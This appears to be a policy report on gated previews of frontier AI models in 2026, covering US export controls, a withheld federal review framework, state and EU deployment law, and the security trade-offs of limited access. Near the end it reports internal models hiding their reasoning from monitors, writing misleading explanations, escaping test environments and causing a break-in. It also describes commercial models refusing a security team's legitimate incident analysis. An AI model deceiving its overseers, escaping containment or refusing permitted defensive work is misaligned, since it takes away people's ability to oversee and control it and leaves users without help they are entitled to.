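| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody at first; some US organizations could use Mythos from June 26 | Invited organizations whose names the government had seen |
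| Delay for the public | 19 days without Fable | 13 days |

The earlier intervention, on GPT-5.6, harmed customers less because nobody had yet built a product that depended on the model. Products built on Fable could suddenly stop working.

### A framework the public can't read

On August 4, officials presented the voluntary framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. They decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

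According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The government must keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them, and log who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Such versions are less likely to change after the tests, but the developer has less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

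The framework exempts open-weight models, although officials told companies they were considering a change, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. This exemption would cover Amazon's Ergo unless officials have since removed it. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can't withdraw open weights after release, which makes reviewing them beforehand more valuable. Voluntary review is easier to enforce informally for closed models, because there are only a few leading developers and the government can threaten their access to the market.

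The Next Web distinguishes between what the government has classified and what it has simply chosen to withhold.

| Information | Public status |
|---|---|
| The executive order | Published |
| Tests of cyber capabilities | Classified |
| The threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified; officials share it with developers "as appropriate" |
| The voluntary framework | Unclassified, but withheld |
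| How officials and developers choose trusted partners | No published criteria |

The government has good reason to keep some test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to rules about who qualifies, how long a review takes or how a company can challenge the result. Secrecy also makes the framework less useful. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that officials have not briefed may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining.

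Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for details of the US AI evaluation framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The government responded with 132 pages of records that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

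In October, the administration dropped its request that American developers not give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same month, a new White House task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Government testing may also be moving beyond hacking. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

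### Is this a licensing system?

The controls on Fable and Mythos were a license requirement while they lasted, because Anthropic needed permission to export the models or provide them to foreigners. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he wrote that "a license is no longer required," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but had no practical way to do so.

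The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June 12 controls a stark contradiction of the executive order issued ten days earlier. The controls contradict the order's spirit, but probably not its text, because the order's disclaimer covers only what its section on frontier models authorizes, and Lutnick relied on separate export powers.

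It is doubtful that those powers cover a hosted model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because the export rules were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Fable's users receive its answers but not its weights. The administration had also rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the legal question remains unresolved.

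The GPT-5.6 preview is a weaker example of licensing. OpenAI faced no order or stated penalty, and described its cooperation as voluntary. But it had just seen the government force its main competitor's best models offline. Altman's public disappointment shows that OpenAI would have acted differently without the request, and the company waited for officials before launching widely. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the request to OpenAI showed the government was not singling out Anthropic.

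Even critics who use the word "licensing" mean something less orderly than an ordinary license, for which a company can read the criteria, submit evidence and appeal a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June 12 decision "arbitrary" because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Under the current system, a developer can't be sure that cooperating will protect it from a later order. Officials could also favor allies or punish critics without anyone outside knowing. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

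The events of June and July therefore support the claim that the government controlled two major releases, one by legal order and one by a request that OpenAI had strong reasons to accept. They don't show that every frontier model now needs approval. For example, Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, but there is no public evidence that officials delayed it. The clearest test would be a developer declining a government request and releasing its model anyway, which no developer is publicly known to have tried since June.

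## When a preview legally counts as a release

The June 2026 executive order left federal review of new models voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have binding rules, some of which apply once a developer "deploys" a model or "places it on the market". If a preview counts as either, the developer must make its disclosures when the first customer gets access; otherwise, many of them can wait until general availability.

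No court or regulator is publicly known to have decided whether a gated preview counts as a release under any of these laws, so the answer depends mostly on the laws' wording.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to an outside party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The one exception is access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

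New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill as introduced that January, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition and exception, word for word. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

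Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the most extensive duties. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue test in the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

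A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report. A "substantially modified" version needs a new report, so a developer could have to publish one for a preview and another for the finished model.

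A preview that fits the evaluation exception is still partly regulated, because other duties don't depend on deployment. Large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York also bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts.

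It is unclear whether the exception depends on the developer's purpose or the customer's, and whether "evaluating" includes a business working out if a model suits its product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzed a July 2025 version of the bill that had the same exception. That version would also have required developers to disclose how much "predeployment access" they gave outside risk assessors and what limits they placed on those assessors. The drafters evidently had safety testers in mind when they wrote about access before deployment. But the exception as enacted doesn't mention safety, so a court could read it more broadly.

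### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for "distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote these definitions and give examples, including access through an application programming interface (API), access through a cloud service, and a copy installed on a customer's own computers. None of these examples requires a minimum number of customers.

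A developer can point to two exclusions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The Act also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, in a passage quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Both exclusions are circular when applied to a preview, because they end once the model is on the market, and the dispute is over whether a preview puts it there.

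The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules offers limited guidance. It treats units handed over for testing before production as not yet on the market, and the AI guidelines say their examples should be interpreted in line with the Blue Guide. However, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to explain developers' obligations during development but gave no significant explanation.

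The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model, from the start of the main pre-training run, as work on the same model. A preview and the finished version are therefore one model, which can be placed on the market only once. If the preview counts as that placement, the developer's duties start then and do not restart at general availability, but the developer must keep its documents up to date as the model changes.

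Some duties come even earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes "systemic risk". The Commission expects developers to estimate this before pre-training begins. This is in tension with the exclusion for development work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still be covered. The guidelines partly support this view, since they count a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

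The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As a guide, trained with more than 10²³ operations and able to generate language, images or video; stricter duties above 10²⁵ |
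| Event that starts the duties | Deployment | First supply on the EU market |
| What the developer owes | Transparency report; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data; for systemic risk, also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

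The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can now inspect models, restrict access to them, and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The state laws work mainly through disclosure. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS points out that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid releasing a model with catastrophic risks, and calls a $1 million fine "hardly a major disincentive" for a company of this size.

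### Three hypothetical previews

Suppose a large American developer has a model above all of these thresholds and offers a preview to customers in California, New York and the EU.

In the smallest version, five firms try the model free for a month, and agree to keep it out of live work and report what they find. This is probably not deployment under the state laws, because the firms have the model mainly to evaluate it. Someone arguing for coverage could say that the firms are deciding whether to buy the model, which has little to do with improving or assessing it. That argument is stronger if the firms spend most of the month using the model for ordinary work and send back only brief comments.

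It is less certain whether giving the same five firms access counts as a release under EU law. Free access and the small number of firms don't help the developer's case. The developer's best argument is that this is pre-production testing, which is plausible if the model is still changing and the firms' reports affect it. If the weights are already final, the test looks more like an early release.

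Now suppose the developer opens the preview to every paying subscriber of a customization program. This is probably deployment in both states, since the definition names "modification" as well as "use". The developer has two replies:

- Its terms may allow only evaluation, as AWS's standard preview terms do. But a developer that advertises a head start in building products will find it hard to argue that evaluation was the main purpose.
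- It could say that subscribers who train their own variants are "developing" the model. If that were enough, though, almost any customer who modified a model would fall within the exception, and the word "modification" in the main definition would do very little.

In the EU, paid access through a cloud service closely matches the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, and offering that access to a large group of customers also looks like a market release. The developer could still argue that the model is unfinished, but the AI Act has no general exemption for unfinished models.

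A preview most clearly counts as a release when a customer builds it into a product and offers that product to the public. The developer has then supplied the model for "combination with other software", and people outside the test depend on it. If the developer had banned public use, it could argue that it gave access only for evaluation. That defense would weaken quickly if the developer learned of the product and allowed it to continue.

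If the customer got the model in the EU, the Commission's guidance treats the model as already on the market and the original developer as its provider, the Act's term for the company that owes the duties. If the customer got the model elsewhere and then launched a product built on it in the EU, the model reaches the EU market at that launch. The developer is still the provider unless it had clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If it had, the customer becomes the provider, so a startup that ignores such an exclusion in its preview terms could take on the legal duties for a frontier model it did not build.

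Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard these lines are to draw. CMS thought it unclear whether the EU had any authority over the model in April 2026, and suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for testing before market placement. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Project Glasswing probably did not count as real-world testing. This is doubtful, because participants used the model to find and fix flaws in software that people rely on. The state definition raises a similar doubt, because the participants' main purpose was to secure their own software rather than to evaluate Mythos.

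Amazon's preview of Nova 2 Pro most resembles the subscriber case. It began in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so California's reporting duty did not apply at launch. Even if it had, the brief verdicts Amazon published might have been enough, because the law requires only summaries. The promised full report never appeared. The EU's duties for new models were already in force, but they would have applied only if Amazon supplied Pro to customers in the EU.

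### When a customer takes on a developer's duties

Under EU guidance, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not usually become its provider, unless the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a change qualifies if the company used more than a third as much computing power as it took to train the original.

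For example, if a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a customer would reach the limit by using 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it. Few customers could afford that, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify. But developers often keep these figures secret. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-sixth of the limit in this example, so customers can become responsible sooner when the developer keeps its figure secret.

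A customer that becomes a provider must document its own changes and training data, but need not describe the whole model. It must also have a copyright policy for the new data, publish a summary of that data, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too. The customer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and reduce its risks.

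Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor when it is unclear who modified a model. Nova Forge customers choose the data and start the training, but AWS keeps the weights. Amazon could argue that the customer made the changes, and the customer could answer that Amazon never gave up control. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

Computing power is simple to measure but a poor guide to safety. Even light fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and it uses far less computing power than the one-third threshold. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should foresee the risks of modifications below that threshold, so a developer that sells customization has a reason to test how ordinary fine-tuning affects its model before opening the service.

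California's law also does not cover most customers. A company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power of its own to pass the 10²⁶ threshold. A customer that fine-tunes a frontier model with a tiny fraction of that computing power does not qualify.

### How company frameworks treat limited access

California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, and New York will soon be able to do the same. Whether a company has broken the law may now depend on how it worded a voluntary policy.

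| Company | What leads to an assessment or report | Does a gated preview count? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The first external deployment of a new frontier model | Probably, since outside customers use it |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model it plans to release, or a major change in how customers can use an existing one | Probably, at least when a wider release is planned |
| Anthropic | A regular schedule, plus the public release of a significantly more capable model | Unclear, because a gated model is neither public nor purely internal |

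Amazon's framework switches between "deployed" and "publicly released", so it can be read either way on whether a preview counts as a release. Anthropic published a risk report for Mythos Preview even though the model was gated and Anthropic's current wording doesn't clearly require a report in that case.

Unclear wording is common in these documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so strict criteria alone don't explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written promises, which may differ from what the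 companies do, and found them often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. They also noted that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises a full assessment before "any access by an outside party" can be fined for skipping one, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate."

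### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 as an "experimental" model. Within days, anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app, but Google had not published a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. Google wanted feedback before a full launch and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already done safety tests and adversarial red teaming.

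The defense is reasonable for a small test of a model that is still changing, but weak for a model open to the public. People could misuse the experimental version as easily as a finished one, and publishing safety results is meant to let outsiders judge that risk while it exists.

Google published a model card on April 16, about three weeks after the release and two months before general availability. Critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google did better in November 2025, when it launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview and simultaneously published a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework.

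SB 53 would probably prevent a similar delay today for any model above its computing threshold. The law does not mention labels such as "experimental" or "preview", and a developer could hardly claim that millions of people were using a free app mainly to evaluate the model.

### GPT-4 in Bing

A partner can also release a model before the developer's checks are complete. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had run a test in India in late 2022 of a version of Bing that used GPT-4, months before GPT-4's public launch. He said Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board, which was supposed to approve such releases, had not approved the test.

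Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it corrected itself and said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model. It also acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. The number of people who saw GPT-4's answers is not public, and there is no public evidence that the tests harmed anyone.

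None of the three laws existed in 2022, and the test took place outside their territory. If a partner did the same in the EU now, the model would probably count as on the market under the Commission's guidance once the developer supplied it to the partner. The developer's documents and risk assessment would therefore be due before the first search user saw an answer, whether or not the developer knew that the partner had started testing.

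## Whether limited access reduces risk, and at what cost

Developers defend gated previews on four grounds. Fewer organizations have the chance to misuse the model or lose control of an account. The developer can monitor those organizations more closely. Defenders get time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The developer can withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

### Fewer users, fewer breaches

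Suppose each organization in a preview has a 0.2 percent chance of a serious breach, such as a thief using its account to plan an attack. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one among n organizations is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

| Organizations | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 150 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 10 |

The 0.2 percent is an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out several things:

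- **Shared suppliers:** If all 50 organizations use the same login service, one theft could expose all of them. In the extreme case, that service is the only way in and has a 0.2 percent chance of failing. The chance of any breach is then only 0.2 percent, but it would hit 50 organizations at once.
- **Unequal security:** Developers tend to admit the most secure organizations first. If the next 100 each have a 1 percent chance of a breach, the chance for all 150 is 67 percent, not 26.
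- **Unequal severity:** A thief who gets a few minutes with a heavily filtered model can do less harm than one who spends weeks with an unfiltered one.
- **Monitoring:** With 50 customers, a developer's staff can investigate every alert. With 5,000, they have to rely more on automatic systems and may notice a breach later.

The calculation also understates the difference between a preview and general availability, because once anyone can sign up, an attacker can get access without breaching a customer.

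A developer that hosts a model can also withdraw it after general release, but withdrawal then hurts more people. When Fable 5 went offline in June, a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, according to Fortune (2026).

### Do defenders get a real head start?

Defenders need extra time because fixing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this race in weekly rounds. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. A better AI model raises each side's chance of completing a step in any given week. The study's estimated chances imply these average times for a single flaw:

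| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Only the defender has it; the attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

These averages do not account for attackers studying a patch to learn about the flaw it fixes, which the full model includes. With this included, giving defenders the AI model first still beat both immediate release and withholding it from everyone in 80 to 95 percent of simulations, depending on the models compared.

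The study is better evidence for having a preview than for any particular length. For Mythos Preview, the best length was about 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. Anthropic released Fable 5 after nine weeks, though Fable's safeguards meant attackers did not get the same tool. A language model playing five security experts estimated the chances, which were not measured from real attacks.

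Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers are stuck with the older model until the preview ends. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption, since attackers may steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders then get a head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the preview ends. In Commey's model, the chance of this is

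μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where τ is the length of the preview in years, and defenders and attackers need 1/μ and 1/λ years on average. For example, suppose defenders need three months on average and attackers need a year. A six-month preview then gives defenders a 73 percent chance of a head start, and a two-month preview gives them 45 percent. If attackers also need only three months, the chance for the six-month preview falls to 49 percent.

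Restriction can backfire if skilled attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. But Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything, because a restriction may still stop less skilled attackers who can't get a similar model elsewhere.

Project Glasswing offers some evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 US participants, including Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the participants more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per organization each month. Vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The size of the effect is uncertain. A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, covering only the first two months after launch, found an increase of about 40 percent.

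It is less clear whether this prevented attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the participants' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. If a company's disclosures rise from 100 flaws to 200 and attackers still use two, the share halves but no attacks are prevented. The participants evidently fixed many flaws that attackers were not yet using. This may prevent attacks later, but Mosk had only about six months of data from after the launch.

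### Who gets left out

The twelve launch partners were all based in the United States. Within days, Indian payment companies including Razorpay and Pine Labs asked Anthropic to let them test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about the model and found that only Germany's had been in contact with Anthropic, and only for discussions, according to Heise's *Anthropic*.

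The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. A month later, after the US export controls, the European Commission said the invitation had not led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). By September 10 ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but could not use the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then it had missed several months of the head start the program was meant to give defenders.

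These reports document delays, not attacks that earlier access would have prevented. But an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how a defender can be hindered when it can't use the best tools. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the company's systems. Commey describes how the company's security team tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran itself. The models' safeguards caused this problem, not exclusion from a preview, but both can leave a defender without help in an emergency.

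Early access could also give participants a commercial lead. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. According to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions". A bank that finds its security flaws sooner may save money and win customers' trust, but Mosk measured only security, not sales or profits.

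Anthropic does not seem to have used the preview to shut out its main rivals. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), which models how AI developers might do this, notes that Google and Microsoft were partners. Exclusion may have reduced Anthropic's influence, since OpenAI was offering the European Commission access to its own cyber model in May (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The stronger complaint is that large companies got an advantage over small ones, and American organizations over foreign ones, because one company chose who could take part.

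A developer can justify giving access first to the makers of widely used software, because one repair to their products protects many people who never get access. But those repairs don't protect a company's own custom systems, which the Indian firms wanted to test. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests full access for the most important and secure defenders, partial access for other trusted organizations, and ordinary safeguards for everyone else, with more defenders gaining fuller access over time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes that developers preserve access for allied countries' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when they restrict it for others. Either plan would be fairer if developers published their criteria and committed to deciding on each application by a set deadline.

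### Scrutiny, publicity and rare faults

Independent security researchers, who often earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk estimates that after the launch, researchers who had worked only on participants' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Part of the drop may reflect a decline that began before the launch. The researchers apparently moved to code where they did not have to compete with the model, which may have made that software safer.

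Researchers who want to study the model itself can't switch to another one. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means. Every additional user adds risk, but in the illustration above, adding ten evaluators to 50 customers would raise the chance of a breach only from 9.5 to 11.3 percent. That increase is worth accepting for findings that don't come from the developer or its chosen customers, provided that the evaluators are as secure as the customers and are free to publish.

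Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, as critics have complained since GPT-2. For Mythos Preview, outside tests support the safety reason for limiting access. According to Mosk, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and the network had no active defenders.

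Restricting access for a sound safety reason can also serve a developer's business. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue and gives a developer data on how people use its model, whether or not it improves security. Closed-model developers also stand to gain if regulators become stricter about open weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A developer can make its safety reason more credible by stating in advance what would end the restriction, so outsiders can tell whether it continues for other reasons.

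Small previews can also miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a preview with 20,000 conversations has an 18 percent chance of revealing it. After general release, ten million conversations would produce it about 100 times. Running more conversations wouldn't be enough if the preview's users all do similar work. Project Glasswing participants did security work, so they could reveal little about how often Fable's later safeguards would interrupt a biology teacher or an ordinary programmer. By September, Anthropic was trying to loosen some of these safeguards because customers complained about frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Widening a preview in steps, with different kinds of users at each step, would reveal more of these problems before general release.

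### General release and public access tiers

| Approach | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate general release | Equal access, and users find faults quickly | Attackers get the model at the same time as defenders |
| Gated preview | Defenders can prepare first | The developer decides who benefits |
| Tiers run by a public body | Someone other than the developer sets the rules | Slow decisions and possible political favoritism |
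| Internal use only | No outside customer can misuse the model | Little outside scrutiny, and the developer keeps most of the benefit |

Immediate general release makes sense for most models because they add little to what attackers can already do. It is riskier when a model gives attackers a large new advantage. In simulations by Landolt and colleagues, giving both attackers and defenders successively better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders barely better off.

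*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which models. In the first of three tiers, anyone could use models for learning, even anonymously. In the second, researchers and businesses might have to register to use more capable models. In the third, only vetted organizations could use frontier models, and the provider would keep records of their use.

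A model's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it acts, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The model would be assigned the highest tier it reaches on any of these. A model with modest capabilities that controls a power grid would therefore be in the top tier.

Public control would address the objection that developers choose who benefits, and it could give excluded organizations someone to appeal to. But it wouldn't guarantee fairness. A US export order interrupted access to Mythos 5, and US officials have withheld their own rules for reviewing models. A national body might also favor its own country's companies. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their plan would concentrate capability in fewer hands and depends on capable institutions and international coordination. Until such bodies exist, a government could require developers to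 publish their selection criteria and create an independent appeals process, without deciding every application itself.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also withhold a model from all customers. Anthropic did this with Model 2, which its staff used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to release.

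The question became more urgent in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said that these models were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

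Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Mills's sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of either company's staff agreed with them.

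Recent incidents support Anthropic's point. Commey cites OpenAI's finding that an internal research model was the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also reported models escaping restricted test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Restricting a model to internal use prevents customers from misusing it, but the model itself or the developer's own staff can still cause harm.

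The public can still benefit from an internal model's work. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. But the developer decides which problems the model works on, and competitors can't use it. Keeping a model internal is reasonable while the developer lacks adequate safeguards, provided that the developer also limits what the model can reach and lets outsiders test it. It is a poor permanent solution, because a few companies could gain a growing advantage from models that hardly anyone else can examine.

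### How to tell whether a preview worked

A developer would need several measurements, since each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | Sign of success | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found before release | Few serious faults appear after release | Faults may stay hidden if few people look for them |
| Time to repair | Fixes reach users quickly even as reports increase | An average of completed repairs leaves out the backlog |
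| People protected | Most users of the affected software have the fix before attackers get a similar model | A company may ship a patch that users don't install |
| Misuse per user | The rate stays low as access widens | Closer monitoring finds more misuse |
| Legitimate work refused | Few refusals, with quick exceptions for emergencies | Users may stop asking |

A developer could estimate the first measure by comparing the faults found during the preview with those found in the following six months. If the preview revealed 40 serious faults and the public found another 10, the preview caught 80 percent of the known faults.

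Time to repair should be measured from the discovery of a flaw until users install the fix. Mosk found that Linux distributions, which package software for users, continued to ship fixes a median of one day after a flaw became public. That is encouraging, but it excludes undisclosed flaws. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 organizations studied. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap suggests a large backlog of undisclosed flaws.

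Developers should report both misuse per user and total misuse. If one of 5,000 preview users misuses a model, the rate is 2 per 10,000. If 100 of 2 million users do so after general release, the rate falls to 0.5 per 10,000, but there are 100 times as many cases. A developer that changes its monitoring between the two stages should also recheck a sample of preview activity with the new system.

A fair test also needs a comparison group, such as similar organizations that joined later. Developers should start keeping these records before a preview begins. Otherwise, Commey warns, nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".
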